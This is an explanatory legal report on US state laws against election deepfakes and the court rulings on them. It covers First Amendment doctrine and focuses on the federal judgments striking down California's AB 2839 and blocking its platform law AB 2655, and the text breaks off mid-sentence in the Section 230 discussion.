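# Court rulings on state election deepfake laws and what they mean for regulating AI-generated persuasion

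## State election deepfake laws and the constitutional tests they face

An election deepfake is a realistic audio clip, image or video, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) or other digital tools, that shows a candidate or official saying or doing something that did not happen. Since 2019 most US states have passed laws that ban such material near an election or require a warning on it. Federal law does not yet regulate such political ads, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Speakers and online platforms have challenged several of the state laws under the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Judges have blocked laws in California and Hawaii, and in September 2026 one found Montana's law likely unconstitutional.

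States worry mostly that someone will release a deepfake days or hours before a vote, too late for anyone to debunk it before the polls close. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a table of state bills kept by an advocacy group that wants more of them to pass, opens with this scenario. Challengers argue that punishing false images of politicians gives officials power over political speech, including jokes about politicians, and that those officials have a stake in the election result.

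### What the laws require

The strictest laws ban the distribution of certain election deepfakes even with a warning label. A recent example is Maryland's law of May 2026, which the AI policy scholar Stefani Langehennig describes in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle to keep up* (2026). It applies to anyone who knowingly or recklessly makes, uses or spreads a deepfake to produce materially false information, with an aim such as influencing how someone votes. There must also be actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, but the statute does not define that harm. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $5,000 fine.

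Many statutes, both bans and milder laws, apply only for a set period before an election. The most common period is 90 days, while Texas uses 30, according to *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, a survey by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

Most states require a label instead. A label, which statutes often call a disclaimer, is a visible or spoken statement on the content itself that someone made or altered it by technical means. Louisiana passed such a law in June 2026. It covers ads that falsely depict state and local candidates, but not candidates for Congress. Leaving out the label can bring up to two years in prison if the ad damaged a candidate's reputation or deceived voters. A labeled ad can keep running. Langehennig notes in the Kansas Press Association article that voters learn from the label how someone made the video, but must still work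 out whether its accusation is true.

Bans and label laws overlap because some legislatures ban deepfakes but make a label a defense. Specialists classify these laws differently. MultiState puts Oregon among the states that ban deceptive fakes whether or not they carry a label, while a survey by the Wyoming Legislature (2024) describes Oregon's statute as a label law.

California went further in 2024 with AB 2655, which required large online platforms to block some deceptive election content, label other content and give residents a way to report content the platforms missed, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*. Few states have tried to do the same. A Vermont bill with platform requirements failed in May 2026, and most state laws exempt platforms altogether. One reason for caution is Section 230, the federal statute that shields online platforms from most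 liability for what their users post.

A few states also require provenance data, which records how a file was made and is attached to or embedded in it, for example as metadata or a watermark. Colorado's rule is the most detailed. It requires the file's metadata to include the disclosure statement, the identity of the tool that made the deepfake, and the date and time it was made. Washington and Utah also have metadata rules.

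Nearly all of these laws have exemptions, typically for news coverage and satire, but they differ over who may enforce them. In most states, the candidate depicted in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for it. Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* contrasts California, where anyone may sue to have a deepfake taken down, with Maryland, where only the state can act. This difference matters a great deal in court, because a law that any political opponent can invoke threatens far more speech than one that only a prosecutor can.

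### How many states have one

Texas enacted the first of these laws in June 2019, and California followed that October. According to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, only five states had such a law before 2024, and twenty more had enacted one by May 2025, when Montana became the twenty-fifth.

The best recent count of states with election deepfake laws is 31. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers, reached that figure in June 2026. According to the Kansas Press Association article, 28 of those states required disclosure and three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) prohibited certain deepfakes even if they carried a warning. The Public Citizen table, last updated on June 15, 2026, also gives 31 if you exclude Hawaii, whose law a court struck down, and Massachusetts, whose law expired in February 2025. Powers Gardner and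 Cleland (2026) still gave the same number on election day in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*.

The count of states with election deepfake statutes overstates how much law is in force. It includes California, where courts have blocked two of its laws, and Montana, where a judge ruled in September that the state's law is likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026).

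### How a court decides that a law is content-based

When someone challenges a speech law, the judge first chooses which constitutional test to apply, and that choice often decides the case. The choice depends largely on whether the law is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of its topic or message.

The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reed et al. v. Town of Gilbert, Arizona, et al* (2015), concerned outdoor signs. The town required permits for them but exempted 23 categories, each with its own limits. An "ideological" sign could measure up to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. A political sign could be even larger during election season. A sign directing people to a church service or similar event could measure at most six square feet and go up only 12 hours beforehand. A small church that relied on signs because it met in borrowed buildings sued after the town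 cited it twice. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the code was content-based and invalid.

His method has two steps. The judge first asks whether the law's text draws distinctions based on the message, either openly by subject or more subtly by the speech's function or purpose. If it does, the law is content-based and the strictest test applies, however innocent the legislature's motive. If the text is neutral, the law is still content-based if the government cannot justify it without reference to what the speech says, or adopted it because of disagreement with the message.

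*Reed* rejected several arguments a state might make that its deepfake law is content-neutral. A law that singles out a whole subject is content-based even if it treats both parties alike. Viewpoint discrimination, which means treating speech differently because of the side it takes, is what the Court called a "more blatant" form of content discrimination. A law that punished only deepfakes that harm a candidate, and not flattering ones, would be open to that charge. A restriction tied to an event, which in *Reed* was an election, is also content-based, because Gilbert's officials still had to read each sign to decide whether it aimed to influence the vote.

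That rule extends easily to election deepfake laws, which apply to a clip because of whom it depicts and what it shows them doing. Three justices thought the rule too mechanical. Elena Kagan, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer, agreed only with the result, and Breyer added that content discrimination should usually be a rule of thumb, not an automatic trigger for strict scrutiny. Their view did not prevail, so a state that wants a less demanding test needs another legal basis for it.

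### Strict scrutiny

Strict scrutiny is the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. Courts presume the law is invalid, and the state must show that it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

Judges readily accept that states have an interest in honest elections, so states rarely lose on that ground. Their laws are more likely to fail because they cover too much or too little. Gilbert's sign code covered too little. Even assuming that tidy streets and safe traffic were compelling interests, the town allowed unlimited large ideological signs while restricting small directional ones that were no uglier or more distracting. Leaving so much of the supposed harm unregulated casts doubt on whether preventing it was the law's real purpose. But in the same opinion, Thomas wrote that a narrow sign rule tailored to safety, such as one for hazard warnings, might well survive.

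Powers Gardner and Cleland want states to punish narrow acts of deception, whatever technology is used. They argue that a tight definition of AI lets a bad actor tell the same lie with another tool, while a loose one covers ordinary photo editing. In constitutional terms, the first law covers too little and the second too much. Some legislatures avoid part of this problem by covering any realistic fabrication, whatever tool produced it, but a court may count that added breadth against the law.

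### The lighter tests for disclosure

States argue that label laws deserve an easier constitutional test because they do not silence anyone. Opponents respond that these laws still compel speech by requiring people to say something they would otherwise leave out. Courts often treat compelled speech as seriously as a ban, but two lines of cases give states more room to require labels.

Campaign disclosure rules face exacting scrutiny, which requires a substantial relation to a sufficiently important government interest. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), which freed corporations to spend on elections but also upheld a requirement that political ads identify their sponsor. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), a case about charities' donor lists, the Court added that such rules must be narrowly tailored, though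 a state need not choose the least restrictive means. Sponsor disclosure is justified on the grounds that voters can better judge a message when they know who is paying for it. An AI label describes the picture rather than the payer, and it is disputed whether exacting scrutiny, which is lighter than strict scrutiny, applies to such labels.

The other line of cases concerns commercial speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised that losing clients would owe no legal fees to disclose that they might still owe court costs. Under Zauderer review, a state may require a business to state factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells if the requirement reasonably relates to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. A campaign ad is not commercial speech in this sense, even when someone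 pays a television station to run it. The test fits companies that sell AI tools more naturally.

### Why a lie can still be protected speech

A deepfake does not lose First Amendment protection simply because it is false. The Supreme Court rejected a general exception for false speech in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), available on FindLaw. Xavier Alvarez, a newly elected member of a California water board, falsely introduced himself at a meeting as a retired marine who had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration. Six of the nine justices held the Act unconstitutional, but they disagreed on why.

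Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for four of them. He reasoned that government may restrict speech by content only within a few historic categories, such as incitement, defamation, fraud, true threats and speech integral to a crime, and that falsehood in general has never been one of them. If government could make this lie a crime, it could compile an endless list of subjects on which lying is criminal. Kennedy then applied "exacting scrutiny" to the Act, by which he meant the strict test, not the campaign-disclosure test of the same name. The government had not shown a direct causal link between lies like Alvarez's and any loss of respect for the medal. Nor had it shown why counterspeech would not be enough. "The remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true," Kennedy wrote, and the press and the public had exposed and ridiculed Alvarez without a prosecutor's help.

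Breyer, joined by Kagan, thought laws against false statements about subjects such as philosophy, religion and history call for strict scrutiny in many contexts. He thought lies about easily verifiable facts add less to public debate, so laws against them deserve a less strict test, which he called intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a court considers whether a law's harm to speech is out of proportion to its benefits, given the alternatives. The Act still failed because it covered any such lie, told to anyone, anywhere.

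Breyer's opinion usefully lists the lies that the law punishes and the limits built into each prohibition. Fraud typically requires a material misrepresentation that the victim relied on and that caused actual injury. Defamation law covers false statements of a kind that harm someone's reputation, and a public official can win only by proving that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Perjury requires an oath and a material lie. Laws against impersonating officials typically focus on the act of impersonation, and some require that it led a person to do something they would not otherwise have done.

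A state defending a deepfake law can draw on Justice Stephen Breyer's concurrence in United States v. Alvarez. Whether a candidate spoke the words in a clip is about as verifiable as whether a man holds a medal, and a realistic fake of a real person looks a lot like impersonation. Breyer also cited, without endorsing them, lower-court rulings that had upheld narrow laws on political speech, including a Michigan law against falsely claiming to be the incumbent. The three dissenters, led by Justice Samuel Alito, would have upheld the Stolen Valor Act, reasoning that knowing lies about hard facts have no value in themselves.

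Breyer wrote that a lie in a campaign is more likely to change what people do, but that prosecuting it is also more dangerous because the prosecution could itself swing the election. No opinion in *Alvarez* commanded a majority, so lower courts had to decide which to follow. Many treat Breyer's narrower reasoning as controlling, but several have still applied strict scrutiny to restrictions on political speech.

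### Earlier laws against campaign lies

States had laws punishing false campaign claims long before generative AI, and much of the reasoning now used against deepfake laws comes from the court rulings that struck down those earlier laws.

In *Rickert v. Washington* (2007), decided before *Alvarez*, Washington's supreme court voted five to four to strike down a ban on political advertising that contained a deliberate or reckless falsehood about a candidate. State regulators had fined Marilou Rickert, a challenger for the state senate, over a brochure about the incumbent's voting record. The statute did not require that the falsehood damage anyone's reputation, so it covered much more than defamation. It also exempted candidates' claims about themselves, which the court reasoned was inconsistent with the goal of protecting voters from lies.

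Minnesota made it a crime to spread campaign material about a ballot question knowing it was false or with reckless disregard for the truth. Groups that campaigned against school-funding measures sued, and in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014) the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which includes Minnesota, struck that provision down. The court applied strict scrutiny rather than the intermediate scrutiny used in *Alvarez*, because *Alvarez* did not involve political speech. The law failed that test partly because counterspeech was available and partly because anyone could file a complaint, so an opponent could tie up a rival in proceedings during the campaign whether or not the rival's claim was false.

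Ohio's version produced the best-known dispute. In 2010, Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, a reference to his vote for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained to the state elections commission and threatened the billboard company with legal action, and the company refused to put the ad up. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), the Sixth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and found several defects in the law. The commission had no way to screen out frivolous complaints early. Nothing guaranteed a final decision before the election, so a false accusation of lying could do damage without ever being corrected. The law also covered falsehoods that were not material, and it reached companies that merely carried the message.

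In *Grimmett v. Freeman* (2023), the Fourth Circuit held that a 1931 North Carolina law was likely unconstitutional. The law banned derogatory reports about candidates that the speaker knew to be false or made with reckless disregard of their truth, and a local prosecutor had investigated an ad by Attorney General Josh Stein's campaign under it. As worded, the law could cover true statements made carelessly. Even if it covered only defamation, which a state may punish, it singled out defamation of political candidates, and a state cannot single out one disfavored topic within a punishable category. A deepfake law could therefore be unconstitutional even if every fake it covered were defamatory.

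States have a fair reply to all four cases. Whether a vote for a health law is a vote to fund abortion is a matter of argument that a commission should not decide, but whether a candidate actually said the words in a recording is a question of fact. This reply is weaker for the many statutes that also require officials to predict whether a clip is likely to mislead a reasonable viewer or hurt a candidate's chances. The rulings also don't bind courts everywhere. *281 Care* binds federal trial judges in Minnesota, but none of the four is binding in California, Hawaii or Montana, which are in the Ninth Circuit.

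### How the challenges reach a judge

A facial challenge is a claim that a law is invalid in general. Courts dislike such challenges, and the Supreme Court repeated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a First Amendment challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. A judge must therefore consider everything the statute covers, including malicious deepfakes.

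An as-applied challenge concerns one speaker's conduct, and a win protects that speaker. The judgment against California's platform law, AB 2655, was of this kind. According to Ballotpedia, it barred the state from enforcing the law against X Corp. and Rumble.

To challenge a law in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, meaning the law has injured them or threatens to. They do not have to break the law first. In a 2014 Ohio case, the Supreme Court held unanimously that a plaintiff may sue before enforcement if they intend to say something arguably protected, the statute arguably forbids it, and there is a credible threat of enforcement. Someone who says their videos are obvious parody may lack standing to challenge a law that covers only convincing fakes, because that law may not threaten them.

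A preliminary injunction stops enforcement while a case proceeds. The challenger must show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor it. In speech cases, a challenger who meets the first requirement usually meets the others. The judge is predicting the outcome from an early record and can rule differently later.

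A permanent injunction follows final judgment, after the judge has decided the merits. The state can still appeal, and an appeals court can revive the law.

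## California's ban on deceptive election media (AB 2839)

AB 2839 made it illegal in California to knowingly spread certain election deepfakes in the months around a vote. John Mendez, a federal trial judge in Sacramento, blocked almost all of it about two weeks after it took effect in September 2024. In August 2025 he held the whole law unconstitutional.

### The parody that led to the lawsuit

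On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr. Reagan", posted one titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". It reworked Harris's first ad as a presidential candidate, mixing real recordings of her speeches with new lines in a clone of her voice. The fake Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire" and says she has learned to hide her incompetence. Elon Musk shared the video on X that day, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom replied on X that manipulating a voice in such an ad should be illegal. Mendez recounted these events, largely from Kohls's complaint, in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024).

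Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655, the law on large platforms, on September 17. An urgency clause put AB 2839 into effect immediately, seven weeks before the presidential election. Kohls sued the same day. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California blogger, filed their own suit on September 30. Mendez merged the two cases in October, according to the docket that accompanies Pollard's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a case summary at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

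### What the law prohibited

AB 2839 barred anyone from knowingly and "with malice" distributing an election message that contained "materially deceptive content". Malice had its defamation-law meaning of knowing or reckless falsehood. *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, by California Attorney General Rob Bonta and two other lawyers for the state (Bonta, Binsacca and Liska, 2025), gives the fullest account of the other terms.

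The law defined materially deceptive content as audio or visual media that someone had intentionally created or altered by digital means such that a reasonable person would wrongly take it for "an authentic record" of what it showed. Small edits, such as adjusting the brightness or removing background noise, did not count. The definition also covered convincing fakes made without AI, using older editing software.

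The content had to falsely portray a candidate, an elections official, an elected official, or voting equipment. A portrayal of a candidate had to show the candidate doing or saying something they had not done or said, and be reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. A portrayal of any of the other three had to be reasonably likely to undermine confidence in an election result. The ban applied for 120 days before an election and, for all subjects except candidates, for 60 days afterward.

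The law covered ads and any other public communication about a candidate, a ballot measure, voting or the vote count, so an ordinary unpaid post on X could violate it.

Candidates who made fakes of themselves, news outlets, and people making satire or parody could publish such material if they labeled it. The parody label had to state that the media "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the label had to stay on screen the whole time, in text at least as large as any other text.

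Anyone who saw or heard the content could sue, as could a candidate, campaign committee or elections official. They could ask a court to stop its distribution and claim damages and attorney's fees, even from someone who had only republished it. They had to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

### The order of October 2024

California first argued that AB 2839 did not restrict protected speech. Bonta, Binsacca and colleagues (2024), in *Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, pointed out that under *Alvarez* a state may still punish lies that cause a legally recognized harm or bring the liar a material gain. They also relied on a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision that upheld parts of an Idaho law against lying to get farm records or a farm job. They argued that a fake that makes a candidate lose an election also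 does tangible harm, and that a fake that destroys trust in a fair result is much like fraud.

Mendez disagreed, and on October 2 he granted a preliminary injunction without hearing oral argument. He wrote that the harms listed in *Alvarez* matched existing legal claims, and that harm to "electoral integrity" was not among them. He also wrote that *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court's 1964 decision on libel of public officials, protects even deliberate lies about the government. This was a weak answer to the part of the law about candidates, because *Sullivan* lets an official win damages over a defamatory lie told knowingly or recklessly, and California had copied that standard. Mendez did not repeat the *Sullivan* argument in 2025.

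The judge accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections, but thought counterspeech and existing kinds of lawsuit would serve it while restricting speech less. He called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He did not decide whether the law was also too vague.

Mendez left one part of the law in force, although neither side had explicitly raised it. It required audio-only recordings to carry a spoken label at the beginning, at the end and at two-minute intervals. He thought this might be compelled speech, but found it reasonable and not unduly burdensome under the factors in *Smith v. Helzer*, a Ninth Circuit decision earlier that year on campaign disclosure rules.

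The surviving requirement for a spoken label probably had little effect. It was a condition of the exception for candidates who made deepfakes of themselves, and Mendez had just blocked the ban that made the exception necessary.

### Why the law faced strict scrutiny

By the time both sides asked for a final judgment in March 2025, California had narrowed its defense. It conceded that AB 2839 regulated speech based on content and had to pass strict scrutiny, but argued that the law was one of the rare ones that could.

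Mendez ruled for the challengers on August 29, 2025, in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He found the law content-based because it applied only to speech about candidates, officials and voting, and because it treated speech as lawful or unlawful depending on whether the speech was true.

He also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, a ground he had not relied on in 2024. It punished fakes that could hurt a candidate or undermine confidence in an election result, but allowed fakes that made a candidate look heroic or a badly run election look clean.

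Finally, he found that the law treated speakers differently. Candidates and broadcasters could publish deceptive material with a label, and broadcasters and websites did not have to pay damages, while people like Kohls were "categorically barred". The difference in damages was real, but "categorically barred" overstates the contrast, since parodists could also publish with a label.

California urged Mendez not to judge the whole law by its effect on comedians. It asked him to weigh the law's unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones, as *Moody* requires in a facial challenge. It listed applications it thought plainly legitimate, including defamatory fakes, a rival candidate's fraud on voters, foreign propaganda, and calls like the one in New Hampshire that imitated Joe Biden and told Democrats not to vote. Mendez agreed that some applications were constitutional but held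 that they could not save a law that discriminates by viewpoint. He relied on *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering "immoral" or "scandalous" trademarks. He did not work through the state's examples, and added only that the unconstitutional applications would regularly outweigh the constitutional ones.

Much of the facial ruling therefore depends on AB 2839 covering only harmful fakes. If the law also covered flattering fakes, a judge would have a harder time skipping the comparison that *Moody* requires. But California had limited the law to harmful fakes partly so that it would resemble defamation law, which also punishes only damaging falsehoods. Dropping the limit would ease the viewpoint problem, but the law would then cover more speech, which would hurt the state at the next step of strict scrutiny. Mendez did not discuss this trade-off.

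### Why it was neither a defamation law nor a fraud law

A state can avoid most of this if its law covers only speech in a historically unprotected category, such as defamation or fraud. Mendez held that AB 2839 went beyond defamation because it punished content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and because it counted harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects" as well as to reputation. It was not a fraud law either, because it did not require that anyone rely on the lie or suffer an actual injury.

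The state replied that these falsehoods aim to manipulate how people vote. Mendez answered that intent to deceive is not enough under *Alvarez*. The state had also argued that a candidate who gains votes by faking an opponent has gained something material. Mendez responded that the law did not target speech that benefits the speaker, which is fair because nothing in its text required a gain.

In a friend-of-the-court brief supporting the state, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, instead compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and laws against misusing a person's likeness. The group conceded that AB 2839 was broader than either.

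Mendez thought AB 2839 differed most from these older laws in who could sue. A defamation plaintiff is the person the lie hurt, but any viewer could sue under AB 2839, and Mendez wrote that the law let almost anyone "act as a censorship czar". The Eighth Circuit had objected to Minnesota's law on false ballot-question claims partly for the same reason.

California had tried to answer this worry in 2024 by arguing that a plaintiff would still need standing, would have to meet the higher standard of proof, and could win only civil remedies. The 2025 opinion does not discuss the standard of proof, but a high standard protects a speaker at the end of a lawsuit. By then, someone who had to hire a lawyer in October may have stopped posting.

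### The state's interest and the narrower laws the judge suggested

The state did win one important point in 2025, when Mendez found that political deepfakes put election integrity at risk and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. He cited the Biden robocall and the state's expert evidence that deepfakes can confuse voters, lower their trust in results and lead some to stay home. Kohls had argued in 2024 that government could restrict political speech only to prevent bribery-style corruption or the appearance of it, a view Mendez rejected in both rulings.

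The law failed because it was not the least restrictive means. Under the precedents Mendez applied, a state must show that the alternatives would fail, and it is not enough that its chosen route is easier. He found that California had not shown it had explored the alternatives. He suggested three ways to write a narrower law:

- The state could punish only false speech that causes a harm the law already recognizes, such as actual interference with voters, coercion or intimidation.
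- It could punish only demonstrably false statements of fact about things like the time, date, place or manner of voting. Mendez cited the law professor Eugene Volokh, who thinks a narrow ban on lies about election procedures raises fewer problems than a ban on lies about candidates.
- It could let only candidates sue, and only those whom unprotected false speech had actually harmed, which would bring the law closer to defamation.

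He also listed options that need no new restriction on speech. People can already sue for defamation, copyright infringement or invasion of privacy. Fact-checkers and opponents can reply. The state could pay for public education about AI or form committees to combat deceptive election content.

Mendez wrote that narrower versions "might" fit the recognized exceptions. He had no such statute in front of him, so these suggestions are not holdings, and another judge could strike down a narrower law without contradicting him.

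Existing claims and narrower laws would address some of the state's concerns better than others. When the legislature passed AB 2839, it gave three examples: a robocall in the governor's voice announcing that polling places had moved, a false image of a candidate taking a bribe, and a fake video of an official admitting that voting machines are insecure. A law about the time and place of voting would cover the robocall. The candidate in the bribery image could sue for defamation, though probably not in time to affect the vote. The fake video is harder to address. California's lawyers argued that existing claims do little about fakes that undermine trust in an election rather than one person's reputation, and Judge Mendez did not answer that argument directly.

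He said little about timing either. The state argued that close to an election, voters may have no chance to learn that a clip is fake. In his 2024 order, Mendez had quoted Justice Louis Brandeis's line that the remedy for falsehood is more speech, but the quotation begins "If there be time". California could have used those words to defend a ban on fakes released the night before a vote, but not a ban that began four months earlier, when there is usually plenty of time to reply.

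On counterspeech, California's expert testified that deepfakes are "sticky", meaning that they keep influencing people who know they are fake, and that they spread faster than corrections. The challengers' expert replied that X's Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts, and the chatbot Grok already do fact-checking at scale. That reply addresses speed and scale but not stickiness. Mendez nonetheless sided with the challengers, finding that the state had offered no substantial evidence that less restrictive methods would not work. The state had the burden of proof, and its lawyers had told him that no important facts were in dispute and that he could decide the case without a trial.

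### Whether the law covered parody at all

California's main response to the comedians was that AB 2839 did not apply to most of their work. The state argued that the law did not cover a *Saturday Night Live* sketch about the president or a video of Newsom taking the first step on the moon, because a reasonable person would not mistake either for an "authentic record". It borrowed this test from defamation cases, in which courts ask whether a reasonable reader could be misled, not whether some actual readers were.

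Mendez found that the plaintiffs' videos fell within the law. Kohls and The Babylon Bee had cloned the voices of Harris, Newsom and Elizabeth Warren, and ordinary people had mistaken such videos for real ones. The state's lawyers had also conceded in 2024, while defending the label requirement, that a voter who saw the Harris video through Musk's post, which did not mention that it was a parody, could have concluded that it was real.

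The concession badly weakened the state's case. The evidence of actual confusion is less convincing, because the reasonable-person test sets such evidence aside. At one point Mendez paraphrased the statute as covering content that appears authentic "in some respect" and left out the reasonable-person requirement. With that requirement included, the law covers less satire than he supposed. But it would still cover some, since a good voice clone can fool a careful listener, and a satirist has to guess in advance whether the law will cover a joke.

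### The label that would "kill the joke"

The state also argued that a satirist who was unsure could add the label and be safe. Its lawyers wanted Mendez to review the label under exacting scrutiny, the lighter test for campaign disclosure rules, which the Ninth Circuit had applied in *Smith v. Helzer*. They argued that the label would not spoil a parody, because parody only works if the audience recognizes it. They also wanted the label on the video itself so that it would remain when the video was shared. Kohls had called his video a parody in the title, but the title disappeared when Musk shared it.

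Mendez held that the label was compelled speech, subject to strict scrutiny. He reasoned that satire is creative work and that courts presume speakers know best what they want to say and how to say it. He did not regard the label as optional, because satirists would feel forced to add it to avoid being sued. A mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire, he wrote, "would kill the joke". The size rule also meant that the label would often fill the whole screen, and the Ninth Circuit had earlier found a health warning on soda ads too burdensome when it took up 20 percent of the ad.

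This part of the ruling has two grounds, with different consequences for other states. A legislature can shrink a label that is too big, but even a smaller label may fail if every compelled label on noncommercial speech faces strict scrutiny. Mendez went a long way toward that broader rule, writing that laws compelling speech for the sake of transparency trigger strict scrutiny even if the setting resembles campaign finance. Taken literally, that would threaten the "paid for by" lines in political ads, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United*, and an appeals court might well narrow it.

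Mendez had been more open to labels in 2024, when he wrote that labeling requirements could be constitutional if a legislature tailored them narrowly enough. But he found that California's parody label would fail even under exacting scrutiny. He also used *Smith v. Helzer* to save the spoken label. He did not mention *Smith* in his 2025 opinion, although the state had based its defense of the label on it. He also did not respond to the point about Musk's post, except to quote the concession against the state.

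### Vagueness

The Fourteenth Amendment requires a law to define what it prohibits clearly enough for people to follow it. Mendez had left open in 2024 whether AB 2839 met this standard, but he now held that it did not, because two of its phrases rest on value judgments. One covers content likely to harm a candidate's "reputation or electoral prospects," and the other covers content that would "falsely undermine confidence" in a result. He gave the example of a satirical AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might delight the candidate's base and repel everyone else, so whether it "harms" the campaign depends on who watches it.

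The state's lawyers had argued that speakers know whether they altered a clip and whether the event happened, and that the malice requirement protects people who make honest mistakes. Neither point helps a speaker who knows a video is fake predict how it will affect a candidate's chances. In 2024 the lawyers had argued that the law's wording on harm to a candidate's "reputation" or "electoral prospects" simply adopted the legal definition of defamation, but that definition covers only harm to reputation.

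At the August 2025 hearing, Mendez's court asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris parody, the video that had started the case. The lawyer took no position, which Mendez treated as a sign that the law was unconstitutionally vague. That is hard to reconcile with his finding earlier in the opinion that videos like this one would violate the statute, and an appeals court might question the inconsistency. However it resolved that question, the statute's phrases about harm would remain a problem.

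### What happened to the spoken label

AB 2839 had a severability clause, which lets a court strike part of a law and keep the rest. California asked Mendez to remove only the font-size rule, so that the parody exception could survive with a smaller label. He refused, reasoning that without the rest of the law, the label would apply to satire but not to more harmful fakes. That was true only because he had already struck down the ban on those other fakes, which would otherwise have been illegal.

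In 2025 Mendez struck down the spoken label for a similar reason. It applied to candidates who published deceptive recordings of themselves, so he now classed it as a rule that singled out certain speakers, and California had not shown why those recordings needed a label more than other deceptive ones. He did not withdraw his 2024 view that a few spoken sentences are a reasonable burden. A state that required them for every deceptive recording could still cite that view, but it would have to overcome his newer view that compelled labels face strict scrutiny.

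### Whom the judgment protects

Mendez held AB 2839 unconstitutional on its face, but his final injunction protects only "the named Plaintiffs" (Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert) from enforcement. The 2024 injunction had no such limit. He gave no reason for the change, but two months earlier the Supreme Court had held in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions that protect everyone.

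The injunction also restrains few people. It binds the attorney general, the secretary of state and those acting with them, but AB 2839 also let candidates, committees and ordinary viewers sue, and the order does not name them. In principle, a candidate could still sue someone other than the three plaintiffs in a California state court, where the judge would not have to follow a federal trial court's ruling. But the defendant could cite Mendez's opinion, which also found that the law violates the free speech clause of California's constitution.

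It is unclear whether California appealed this judgment. The Clearinghouse page lists the case as ongoing, but that may refer to the challenges to AB 2655, which are part of the same case. The judgment stands unless a higher court reverses it. Other judges may adopt its reasoning but are not required to.

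## California's removal and labeling duties for platforms (AB 2655)

AB 2839 targeted the people who post election deepfakes, while its companion, AB 2655, put duties on the websites that carry them. Mendez blocked both laws, but on different grounds. He held that Section 230 overrides AB 2655 and did not decide whether that law violates the First Amendment. California has appealed.

### What platforms had to do

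AB 2655 took effect on January 1, 2025, and applied to websites, apps, search engines and advertising networks with at least a million users in California. Its definition of materially deceptive content nearly matches AB 2839's. The law's full text, which appears in an appendix to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), contains three duties.

- **Reporting.** A platform had to give Californians an easy way to report deceptive election content. It had to answer each report within 36 hours and say what it had done.
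- **Removal.** Within 72 hours of a report, a platform had to take down much the same fakes of candidates, elections officials and elected officials that AB 2839 barred people from posting. This duty also began 120 days before an election, but it continued for 60 days afterward only for content about elections officials. The platform also had to find and remove copies and "substantially similar" posts.
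- **Labeling.** From six months before an election, a platform had to label fakes posted too early for the removal duty, along with other deceptive content in political ads and election messages. The label said that the image, audio or video "has been manipulated and is not authentic", and users had to be able to click on it for an explanation.

Platforms had to remove or label content only if they knew that it met the law's conditions or recklessly disregarded that fact. AB 2655 also exempted satire and parody outright, whereas AB 2839 required parodists to add a label.

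A candidate, elected official or elections official who had reported a post and disliked the platform's response could ask a court to order the platform to remove or label the post. The attorney general and any district or city attorney could also seek such an order. Plaintiffs could not win damages and had to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence. Courts had to give these suits priority. The law created no right to sue over a post that a platform had wrongly removed.

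### How Section 230 works

The main clause of Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. When Kohls uploads his Harris video to X, Kohls, rather than X, is the provider.

A service can lose Section 230 protection for content it helps to make. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit let a housing discrimination claim proceed against Roommates.com because the site had required users to answer questions about traits such as sex and sexual orientation. AB 2655 expressly covered chatbot output, and Section 230 might not protect a platform when a fake is made with the platform's own AI tool. This question did not arise in the platforms' case because California conceded that the content at issue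 came from other people.

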